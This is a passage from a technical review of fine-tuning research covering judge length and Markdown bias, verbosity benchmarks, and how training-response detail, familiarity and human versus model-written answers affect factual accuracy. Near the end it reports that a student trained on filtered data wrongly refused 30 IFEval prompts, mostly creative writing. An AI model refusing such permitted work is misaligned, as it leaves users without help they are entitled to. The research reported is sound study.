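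| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

Llama and the two Gemini models favoured longer answers even when the extra text was supposed to add nothing. GPT-4o and Claude did not, but they almost always chose the complete answer in the second set, where it was also the longer one. A general preference for length therefore can't explain their choices in that set. It could explain the other three models' choices, because a judge that always picked the longer answer would also get a perfect completeness score.

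The differences between judges are approximate. Claude's −0.12 means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the 50 padding pairs, the version meant to be padded was shorter than the original, so the longer answer was the unpadded one. Shortened answers that stopped before reaching a conclusion were also easy to spot. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

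Better prompts for the judge didn't remove the preference for length. Soumik tried a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and for scores on five criteria, including completeness, and showed each pair in both orders. Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, rose from 58.0% to 69.5%. But both judges became more favourable to padding, with Claude's padding score rising from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28. This may be because criteria such as completeness lead the judge to look for reasons to prefer the longer answer.

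Layout affected most of the judges more than length did. Soumik gave them pairs with the same content in Markdown and in plain prose. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and +0.68 for Claude, but only +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people judged 30 of the pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time, whereas every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on only about half the pairs, so their average is a rough guide. A student model that learns to use headings and bullet points from its teacher could therefore win more often with these judges without giving better answers.

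People often want the additional information in longer answers, and judges tend to reject plain repetition, so the evidence doesn't support treating the whole preference for detail as an error. But some judges also reward elaboration that adds nothing, and a win rate can't show how much of a student model's advantage comes from useful information and how much from empty elaboration. A developer who relies on one judge should first test it with padded answers.

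### Excess length when a short answer is enough

For some requests, a short answer is almost certainly better. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 such requests for a test called YapBench. Sixty are unclear messages, such as "help" or a row of dots, which call for a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 are factual questions with a short answer, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a command.

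The researchers wrote the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient for each prompt. If that answer has $B_i$ characters and the assistant's answer has $L_i$, the excess length is

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0, L_i - B_i)$$

The minimal answer to "Who wrote *1984*?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, so its score is 12. A low score may therefore mean only that the assistant used a full sentence. The count excludes Markdown symbols, as well as hidden reasoning where the provider reports it separately. An assistant's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three categories.

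Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models and model settings. The table gives the median excess characters for nine of them.

| Assistant | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 | 100.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226.0 |
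| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 | 285.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 234.5 | 303 | 741 | 426.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 539.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427.0 |

Of the 76 assistants, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest, was the most concise, and GLM-4.5 was the wordiest. Most were wordy in some situations and brief in others. GPT-5, for example, added almost nothing to factual answers but wrote a lot in reply to unclear messages. When the whole message was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson. For code, the excess was often explanations and variations of a command that was already complete.

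Newer models were slightly wordier on average, but release date explained only about 4% of the variation across 57 models (a correlation of 0.21). Turning on a reasoning mode had no consistent effect. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, but halved DeepSeek-V3.2's score and tripled Qwen-Plus's.

The researchers estimated the cost of the surplus text by multiplying each model's surplus tokens by its price at the end of 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most expensive, at $2.71 per 1,000 prompts, followed by GPT-4 Turbo at $2.66. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $1.65. GPT-4 was the third most concise model but cost $1.39 because its tokens were expensive. These amounts are negligible for one user, but a service that answered ten million such prompts a day with Gemini 2.5 Pro would spend about $27,000 a day on the surplus text.

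YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, since its questions are easy for almost any assistant. It also depends on the researchers' view of what makes an answer sufficient. Someone who asks who discovered penicillin may be glad to learn about the scientists who turned it into a medicine, although DeepSeek-V3.2's several paragraphs go well beyond the question.

YapBench also cannot show how much of the excess length comes from SFT data, because it tests only finished assistants. GLM-4.5 may write more than GPT-3.5 Turbo because its SFT responses were longer, because later training rewarded longer answers, or both. Developers of commercial assistants rarely release the intermediate versions needed to separate these causes.

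## What copied detail does to factual accuracy

A student model that copies its teacher's level of detail doesn't necessarily gain the teacher's knowledge. It can make more false statements than it did before fine-tuning, in answers that crowd workers and LLM judges still rate highly.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs to see how much of its ability the models would acquire. They used GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion. The training data combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a corpus that pairs them with human answers, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord servers. They varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

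About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

Results differed on tests with answer keys. Natural Questions tests knowledge of short facts of the kind found in Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, which was 31% for ChatGPT.

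| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT data for this kind of question | 22 | 27 |

Training on the broad data lowered both student models' scores. Adding more of it also did not improve results on tests of general knowledge or programming, but using a larger base model did.

Narrow imitation worked much better. For the last row, ChatGPT wrote 6,000 question-answer pairs modelled on ten from the test's validation set, and the 13-billion-parameter student came within four points of ChatGPT. Format may explain part of this contrast. The test is scored by exact match, and the prompt for the narrow data specified answers of "just a few words", so students trained on it learned to answer in the required form. A student that gives wordier answers could lose points even when it is correct.

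The broad data did teach the student ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the student trained on 150 million tokens and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The correlation between the student's answer lengths and ChatGPT's rose from −0.11 to 0.62, close to the 0.67 between two sets of ChatGPT answers. GPT-4 classed 98% of the student's answers as authoritative in tone, up from 57%.

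In one example, ChatGPT and the student model both explain how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, using an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly right, while the student's is wrong throughout. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had little reason to prefer either.

### How far the finding still holds

Base models and teachers have improved greatly since 2023, but broad instruction data still seems to add few facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the large Tülu 3 mix, much of it written by GPT-4o, and another on 3,468 human-written OpenAssistant responses. The Tülu model followed instructions better, scoring 71.7% on IFEval against 57.5%. But when the two models wrote biographies, evidence supported only 34.4% of the Tülu model's claims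 and 36.0% of the OpenAssistant model's.

The 2023 conclusion was too pessimistic about reasoning. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position. A student based on Qwen3-4B improved from 17.4% to 23.9% on competition maths problems it had not trained on. They also used a teacher that had learned the answers to 809 questions about 2026. That teacher answered 84.6% correctly, but its student's score fell slightly, from 11.3% to 9.6%.

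The training objective largely explains why the facts didn't transfer. This method usually minimises the reverse KL divergence between the student's probabilities $P_S$ and the teacher's $P_T$:

$$D(P_S \parallel P_T) = \sum_k P_S(k) \log \frac{P_S(k)}{P_T(k)}$$

Reverse KL multiplies each token's term by the student's own probability for that token. If the student gives the right name a probability near zero, that name adds almost nothing to the loss. Forward KL uses the teacher's probability as the weight instead, so a name with high probability under the teacher counts heavily even if the student has never associated it with the question. In tests with artificial facts, switching to forward KL raised the student's recall from 11% to 54% for Qwen3-4B and from 33% to 94% for Gemma-2-2B.

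SFT resembles forward KL in this respect, because it penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens in the training response. It can therefore teach facts that appear directly in the training data. Tang and Yang's knowledgeable teacher had learned its 809 answers through SFT, and the narrow ChatGPT imitation also trained on questions much like those in the test. A broad collection of conversations has too few examples on any one subject to have the same effect.

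Newer student models still copy habits that don't suit them. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), students of reasoning models copied their teachers' wordy reasoning and used it even where a simpler approach would have worked. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that students can inherit a teacher's overconfidence and make up facts, most often on questions that depend on stored knowledge.

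### Why longer answers contain more errors

Fine-tuning teaches a model roughly how long a biography should be, but the right length depends on how much the model can recall about the person. Suppose a model can recall 12 facts about a minor painter with 95% accuracy and is right 30% of the time when it guesses at others. A 12-fact biography will contain about 11 true statements and, on average, fewer than one false one. If the training data have taught the model to write 30-fact biographies, the other 18 will add about 5 true statements and 13 false ones. The biography becomes more informative, but its accuracy falls from 95% to 56%.

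*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of length by changing only the number of words requested from GPT-4o. Software split each response into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia, then checked any that Wikipedia didn't support against Google results. Its verdicts agreed with those of human annotators 89% of the time.

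For biographies of 183 people, accuracy fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% in the shortest responses to 96.9% in the longest. Longer responses also contain more facts. If the number of facts grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography has almost nine times as many errors as a 100-word one.

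The researchers tested three possible causes:

- **Earlier errors lead to later ones.** They put an error into the first sentence and had GPT-4o continue. Accuracy in the remaining sentences was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original first sentence.
- **A long preceding text makes accuracy harder to maintain.** They requested a 200-word section on the person's career after another section of varying length. The career section's accuracy stayed between about 92% and 93%.
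- **The model runs out of facts it can recall reliably.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 points.

Zhao and colleagues therefore favour the last explanation. However, they tested only one model, and they changed the prompt rather than the training data. Their experiment shows what happens when a model has to write more than usual, which training on long responses also makes it do.

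Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found that a model's earlier errors strongly affected its later accuracy. In one of their tasks, models converted a DNA sequence by replacing each letter with its partner. The researchers corrupted or corrected letters in the answer so far and had the model continue. Corrupting letters clearly lowered the accuracy of later ones. Extra length also lowered accuracy, but 95% of its effect had occurred by about the 67th letter.

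Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Converting DNA letters requires one simple rule, so the model can't run out of facts, and a run of wrong letters gives it a wrong pattern to continue. Most facts in a biography don't depend on each other in this way. Zhao and colleagues also altered just one sentence, so their result doesn't rule out a stronger effect from many early errors.

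### Shortening the training responses

Ghosh and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on LIMA and, separately, on LIMA-Simple, a version that GPT-4 had shortened, to test whether the shortened data would lead to fewer false statements. GPT-4 scored both models' answers from 1 to 5 for qualities including factuality, helpfulness and depth.

The LIMA-Simple student scored higher for factuality and helpfulness but tended to lack depth. Four expert raters also compared the answers and found cases where the original student had added false details to lengthen a response and the LIMA-Simple student had not. However, when the model had enough knowledge of the subject, the original student's longer answer could be accurate and more useful, so shortening every response would remove some useful detail.

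The experiment can't show that length alone caused the errors. When GPT-4 removed details, it probably removed many facts that the 7-billion-parameter model hadn't learned, so the shortened data were also more familiar to that model. Human-written training responses raise the same problem, because people often include facts that the model being trained hasn't learned.

Ghosh and colleagues also propose that a fully tuned student may borrow phrases from training examples about similar subjects, which could cause errors in short answers too. One student, when asked about the largest and shortest words in English, drew on examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. Human raters traced 87% of 1,000 false or unhelpful phrases from fully tuned students to related training examples. For students trained with LoRA, which changes the base model's predictions much less,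 they traced only 13.9% of 500. This difference is too large to be explained by the chance matches that raters will sometimes find when they look for related examples.

### Human-written responses can have the same effect

Human-written training responses can also make a model less accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 OpenAssistant instructions, each paired with its best human response. They compared this model with others trained on responses that the untuned Llama 2 had written when given five similar human examples.

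Their main measure was FActScore, which tests the accuracy of biographies. Software splits a biography into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the average share of supported facts over the $N$ biographies:

$$\text{FActScore} = \frac{100}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{supported facts in biography } i}{\text{all facts in biography } i}$$

A biography with 9 supported facts out of 20 scores 45. The original version of the score penalises biographies with fewer than ten facts, but Lin and colleagues left out the penalty and used a separate test of helpfulness instead, so their score doesn't reward completeness. The table shows their results for 183 people. The last column is the AlpacaEval win rate against the model trained on human responses.

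| Source of training responses | FActScore | Correct facts | False facts | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| People | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 50.0 |
| The untuned model | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 48.1 |
| The untuned model for factual instructions, people for the rest | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 51.2 |

After training on human responses, the model included about 19 more facts per biography, but only about 30% of the added facts were correct. Training on the untuned model's own responses instead reduced the fall in FActScore by almost half, and combining the two sources reduced it by slightly more than half without making the model less helpful.

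Part of the initial fall may come from the prompts, because the untuned model saw five example biographies before it wrote, while the tuned models received only the request. The benefit of self-written responses also varied with the test. On 241 factual instructions from AlpacaEval, self-written responses scored 42.0 and human responses 38.6. On another set of 141 knowledge-heavy instructions, human responses scored slightly higher, at 54.4 compared with 53.3.

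A smaller experiment separates the effects of familiarity and length more clearly. Lin and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write biographies with access to retrieved documents, which raised its FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained one copy of the model on these biographies and another on biographies written without documents. The first copy scored 35.7 and the second 37.9. Both wrote about 13 correct facts per biography, but the first wrote about two more false ones. Training on the more accurate biographies produced a slightly less accurate model, apparently because they contained facts that the model couldn't recall by itself.

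The effect was much larger in preference training. When the researchers trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to its own, its score fell to 23.5 and its biographies averaged almost 35 false facts each.

### Guessing or forgetting

Researchers disagree about why unfamiliar facts in the training data increase errors. One explanation, which Gudibande and colleagues endorse, is that the model learns to guess. If a training response contains a name the model can't recall, SFT still rewards the model for confidently producing a name. The model may then guess confidently on other questions it can't answer.

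Another explanation is that fine-tuning can interfere with how the model retrieves facts. According to earlier work described in *PRISM* (2026), fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can suppress the cues specific to each subject. The model then gives a generic but plausible answer, even when it has the right one stored.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that learning new facts makes a model forget old ones. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that weren't in the training data.

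Accuracy on those held-out facts peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. Training only on known facts kept accuracy near 96%. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

To find the cause of the forgetting, researchers taught the model invented places and the countries they belong to. Some places had realistic names such as "Bergadena", and others had random labels such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points for the realistic names but by no more than 4 for the random labels. With 10,000 facts, the drop grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more similar to those of real cities.

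The researchers explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of links between vectors for subjects and vectors for answers. Suppose the model learns that subject $j$ has answer $a$. The score of any answer $y$ for an older subject $h$ then changes by

$$\eta \, \langle u_y, \, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \times \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the vectors for the two subjects, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the answer vectors, and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The angle brackets measure how much two vectors point in the same direction. If "Bergadena" and "Milan" have similar vectors, learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A random label has a less similar vector, so it has much less effect.

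Kaplan and colleagues think guessing alone can't easily explain these results, because the model learned to answer unfamiliar questions in both conditions. But they counted errors only on questions that the model had previously answered correctly, and a model that has learned to guess would make most of its new errors on questions it couldn't answer before. Both processes could contribute to the false facts in a biography.

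The forgetting explanation suggests a remedy, self-distillation, that keeps the unfamiliar facts in the training data. The researchers trained the model briefly on known facts, saved a copy, then penalised the model for moving away from the copy's predictions. This cut the loss on held-out facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

The method also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca. Self-distillation ended 3.1 points above the untuned model in accuracy, while standard SFT ended 2.6 points below it. Compared with the highest accuracy seen in any run, self-distillation ended 1.7 points lower and standard SFT 7.4 points lower, but the 7.4-point gap overstates the damage from standard SFT because the untuned model was also below that peak. Self-distillation also had a slightly higher AlpacaEval score than standard SFT.

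### Fitting the training data to what the model knows

If guessing is the main problem, developers should remove facts that the model can't recall. Becker and colleagues call this knowledge-aligned SFT and compared several versions of it with Qwen 3 4B and the OpenAssistant responses:

- *FLAME* replaces the human responses to factual instructions with the base model's own.
- UNIT-cut deletes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
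- Evidence Rewrite starts with the base model's own response and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- Recall Rewrite keeps the claims in the human response that the base model can recall.

For Recall Rewrite, GPT-5 mini splits each response into claims and writes five questions about each knowledge-dependent claim. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. About 79% of the knowledge-dependent claims counted as known. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

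The researchers tested the students on biographies of 500 people and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 subjects of many kinds. Except for the refusal counts, the results in the table exclude refusals.

| Training responses | Refusals, biographies | Supported claims, biographies | Share supported, biographies (%) | Share supported, WildHalu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human responses | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0 | 76.6 |
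| *FLAME* | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0 | 73.0 |
| UNIT-cut | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1 | 81.2 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3 | 80.1 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2 | 84.2 |

*FLAME*'s method brought no improvement here, although it did for Lin and colleagues. Their base model had 70 billion parameters, while this one had 4 billion and probably wrote more errors into its own training responses. Evidence Rewrite did better after removing unsupported claims, which fits that explanation.

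The student trained with Recall Rewrite gave the most accurate answers but refused to write half of the biographies. Based on the figures, it made about 2,000 unsupported claims, compared with 9,000 for the student trained on the original responses, but it also made only half as many supported claims. Becker and colleagues' version of FActScore exaggerates the improvement, from 34.1 to 76.4, because it counts a refusal as fully supported. UNIT-cut removed about a third of the unsupported claims with almost no loss of supported ones, which may be better for users who want an answer.

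Recall Rewrite's student also wrongly refused 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, most of them for creative writing. These refusals account for its lower score on that test. Its average over four general tests was 68.9%, against 69.8% for the original responses.

The researchers tested the effect of unknown facts more directly by building three training sets with the same prompts and the same number of refusals, but different shares of known claims. When all the claims were known, evidence supported 51.8% of the student's claims in biographies. Making half the claims unknown lowered that figure to 39.5%, almost as much as making all of them unknown, which lowered it to 39.1%.

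The set with only known claims also had the most detailed responses, averaging 16.5 claims each, compared with 12.6 in the set with only unknown claims. It did not produce the least accurate student, which it should have if detail in the training data were the main cause of errors. Its student refused more often, which probably let it avoid some of the hardest subjects, but the result still suggests that developers can train on detailed responses without losing accuracy if the model already knows the details.

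## Training on human or model responses under controlled conditions

To compare human and model responses fairly, researchers collect both for the same instructions and train the same base model separately on each set. In most such experiments, the model trained on model-written responses performed better. Researchers explain this in different ways, and the result can reverse when performance is measured differently.

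### Human answers, rewrites and direct answers

Li and colleagues trained student models on the human and model answers whose style they had compared, and also on model rewrites of the human answers. They prompted the model to keep the human answer's meaning but write as if it had never seen that answer. The rewrites therefore express a person's ideas in a model's wording and layout, while in the direct answers the ideas also come from the model. For example, a person explained FIFA's opposition to instant replay by mentioning football's uncertainty, global reach and few stoppages. GPT-3.5's rewrite gave the same reasons in different words, but its direct answer began with disruption to the flow of the game.

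The researchers kept only the instructions where each rewrite had about the same perplexity as the human answer, which removed more than 90% of their 10,000 coding questions. They used LoRA to train CodeLlama 7B on the coding answers and Llama 3 8B on the LIMA answers.

The coding students then wrote programs in four languages. Their score, Pass@1, is the share of problems solved in a single attempt. Software checks each solution by running it. The LIMA students' score is a length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. In the table, "spread" means standard deviation, and the type-token ratio covers only function words.

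| Training responses | LIMA: mean perplexity | LIMA: spread of perplexity | LIMA: win rate (%) | Coding: spread of type-token ratio | Coding: correctness | Coding: Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.42 | 1.53 | 1.93 | 24.23 | 3.70 | 26.56 |
| GPT-3.5, rewrites | 4.02 | 1.52 | 3.64 | 8.16 | 3.70 | 29.82 |
| GPT-3.5, direct | 2.51 | 0.64 | 5.67 | 8.14 | 3.45 | 31.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, rewrites | 3.51 | 1.45 | 3.96 | 11.90 | 3.54 | 29.82 |
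| Llama 2 70B, direct | 2.09 | 0.42 | 6.25 | 13.52 | 2.71 | 30.89 |
| Llama 2 13B, rewrites | 3.10 | 1.19 | 3.77 | 7.46 | 2.68 | 26.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, direct | 2.06 | 0.38 | 6.22 | 8.86 | 1.70 | 26.42 |

On LIMA, training on GPT-3.5's rewrites of the human answers almost doubled the win rate, and training on GPT-3.5's direct answers almost tripled it. All the win rates are low because the opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, is much stronger. The pattern was the same with the other two teachers. Li and colleagues conclude that when answers are of similar quality, training on those with a more consistent style produces a better student model.

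In the coding data, a more consistent style did not make up for serious errors. Llama 2 13B's direct answers varied much less in style than the human answers, but their correctness score was less than half as high. The student model trained on them did no better than the one trained on human answers.

On LIMA, training on the same weak teacher's answers did no harm. GPT-4 again rated its direct answers lowest of the seven sets, but the model trained on them won more often than the model trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Errors may matter less for open-ended requests, or the Llama model that judged the trained models' responses may have missed them. The weak teacher and its student are also Llama models, so a shared style may have raised the student's score. Controlling for length doesn't remove a judge's preference for familiar wording or layout.

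The coding scores, which don't depend on a judge's taste, vary with the amount of data. When Li and colleagues used all 10,000 coding questions without the perplexity filter, the students trained on human answers and on GPT-3.5's rewrites had almost the same Pass@1 (31.65% and 31.66%). The rewrites were still far more consistent in style, and the student trained on them kept a small lead when given ten attempts at each problem. The student trained on GPT-3.5's direct answers still did clearly better, with a Pass@1 of 35.11%. In the larger dataset, then, GPT-3.5's wording added little by itself, and most of the advantage came from its own solutions.

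### Answers that are familiar to the student

Another explanation is that models learn better from text that resembles what they would write. Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, trained two chat models, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, on up to 1,000 examples from each of five reasoning and coding tasks. All five tasks came with human-written solutions or explanations, and GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote alternative answers to the same questions. The table shows the trained models' accuracy in per cent on new questions from the same task.

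| Task | Mistral: human | Mistral: GPT-4 | Mistral: Claude | Llama: human | Llama: GPT-4 | Llama: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 43.4 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 | 42.8 | 43.3 |
| Algebra (MATH) | 20.6 | 30.2 | 27.7 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 13.7 |
| Common sense (ECQA) | 68.0 | 72.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.3 | 36.6 | 37.2 | 14.6 | 15.9 | 14.0 |
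| Programming (MBPP) | 27.6 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 20.0 | 20.2 | 20.4 |

Training on GPT-4's answers worked better than training on human ones in all ten comparisons, and training on Claude's did in nine, although several of the differences for Llama were tiny. Mistral solved 41.3% of the school maths problems before training, so training on 1,000 human solutions raised its accuracy by only about two points.

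Human answers also did more damage to other skills. Mistral's accuracy on school maths fell to 25.8% after training on the human explanations for the common-sense questions, but was 46.2% after training on GPT-4's.

Greater detail may explain part of the advantage of model-written answers over human ones, but not all of it. Ren and colleagues tested this on the algebra problems by asking GPT-4 for different amounts of detail and training Mistral on the results. Training on GPT-4's ordinary answers, which averaged 329 tokens, gave an accuracy of 30.2%. Accuracy was only 23.9% with step-by-step answers, which averaged 452 tokens, and 22.3% with human solutions that GPT-4 had expanded into detailed steps, which averaged 484 tokens. Both longer versions still gave higher accuracy than the original human solutions, which averaged 162 tokens.

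The researchers argue that the rest comes from familiarity, which they measure by the student's perplexity on an answer before training. As in the Dolly comparison, model-written answers had much lower perplexity than human ones, even when a different model had written them. This could matter because SFT makes the largest updates on tokens to which the student assigned low probability, so when the style is unfamiliar, part of the training goes toward changing the student's wording.

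In one experiment, GPT-4 and Claude answered each question and then paraphrased the answer, so that the meaning stayed fixed. The versions were sorted into low-perplexity and high-perplexity sets. On algebra, Mistral scored 30% after training on GPT-4 answers with an average perplexity of 2.10, and 23% after training on versions with an average of 4.66. Training on the low-perplexity set gave higher scores in all 12 comparisons (two teachers, two students and three tasks), by 0.1 to 10.7 points.

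The two sets may differ in quality as well as familiarity. The students' scores on the low-perplexity Claude set exactly match their scores on Claude's original answers, so the high-perplexity set probably consists of the paraphrases. Rewording a worked solution can introduce mistakes or awkward phrasing, and either could make it a worse example.

In another test, the student wrote the first draft, and GPT-4 then copied the correct parts and changed as little as possible to fix the rest. For Mistral, these corrected drafts had an average perplexity of 2.47, compared with 3.81 for GPT-4's own answers, and were 19% shorter. Mistral's accuracy averaged 46.8% over the five tasks with either set. Llama's was slightly higher with the corrected drafts (33.2% against 31.8%).

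Ren and colleagues take this as evidence that familiarity helps, because GPT-4's own answers should have had better reasoning. But Mistral did not improve overall when perplexity fell by about a third, so familiarity seems to help less once the answers are already fairly familiar.

Some of the benefit doesn't require a stronger teacher. The researchers had Mistral rewrite the human solutions in its own style and kept the rewrites that reached the right answer. For school maths, 73.7% of the rewrites passed, and training on those gave 51.0% accuracy, compared with 43.4% for the full set of human solutions. For algebra, only 24% passed. When training was limited to those questions, accuracy was 19.6% with the rewrites and 17.4% with the human solutions.

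*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape LLM Alignment Quality* (2025), a larger comparison of datasets and base models, also reports that datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to bring larger gains. Perplexity predicted these gains better than either average text length or the similarity in subject between the training data and the test, though these are only correlations.

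### Experts and models summarising court opinions

The human answers in these experiments came from forum users and the builders of existing datasets. In *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*, Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) compared models with trained experts instead. They trained Qwen3 models on summaries of 1,000 Canadian court opinions, with the summaries written by legal experts, GPT-5 mini or Qwen3-14B. They asked GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-14B for about 250 words, close to the 270-word average of the expert summaries in the test set, so length should explain little of the result. They scored each trained model by the average share of an opinion's important legal arguments that its summary covered.

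| Training summaries | Smallest student (0.6 billion parameters) | Largest student (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41–51% | 65–66% |
| Legal experts | 60% | 51–53% |
| GPT-5 mini | 55% | 74% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62–63% | 78% |

The ranges include results with and without the student reasoning before it writes. Training on expert summaries improved the smallest student, which did better with them than with GPT-5 mini's, but made the largest student worse than it had been without training.

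The expert summaries may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers cut the training opinions to 4,096 tokens. An expert summary could include arguments from the missing text, and training on it would teach the student model to make up content.

The two teachers wrote almost equally good summaries, each covering about 74% of the arguments, but all the students learned more from Qwen3-14B's. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that this is because the students belong to the same model family as Qwen3-14B, so its summaries were closer to what they would have written. Familiarity explains this gap more naturally than consistency does, since each set of summaries came from a single model.

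### Familiarity or consistency

Familiarity and consistency are hard to separate because they usually occur together. Li and colleagues measured perplexity with Llama 3 8B, which was also their LIMA student, so their figures measure how familiar each dataset was to the student. Ranking the seven LIMA datasets by mean perplexity gives the same order as ranking them by its spread, so the rank correlation with win rate is equally strong for both, at about 0.93.

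The link between low average perplexity and consistency is partly arithmetical. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so when a set of answers has an average close to 1, their perplexity has little room to vary. A fairer measure of consistency would be the spread of the logarithm of perplexity, or the spread divided by the mean.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of familiarity. In a follow-up, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, define the familiarity of an answer $\hat{y}$ as its average similarity to the answers the student might give:

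$$F(\hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M}\left[s(y, \hat{y})\right]$$

Here $y$ is an answer drawn from the student $M$, and $s$ measures how similar two answers are in meaning. If only an exact match counts as similar, $F$ is the probability of the answer, which is used to calculate perplexity. But a student might phrase the same solution in many ways, each of them improbable. Perplexity would then understate how familiar the solution is.

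The researchers found cases in which training on answers with lower perplexity led to lower accuracy. On school maths, Mistral reached 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers, which had a perplexity of 1.96 for Mistral, and 62.7% after training on step-by-step answers, which had a perplexity of 2.09. Their alternative, self-aligned perplexity, first shows the student model one of its own answers to a different question as an example of style, then measures the perplexity of the candidate answer. It correctly favoured the step-by-step answers. Using this measure to choose a type of answer for each task gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average type and about 63.5% for the best single type, so the practical gain was small.

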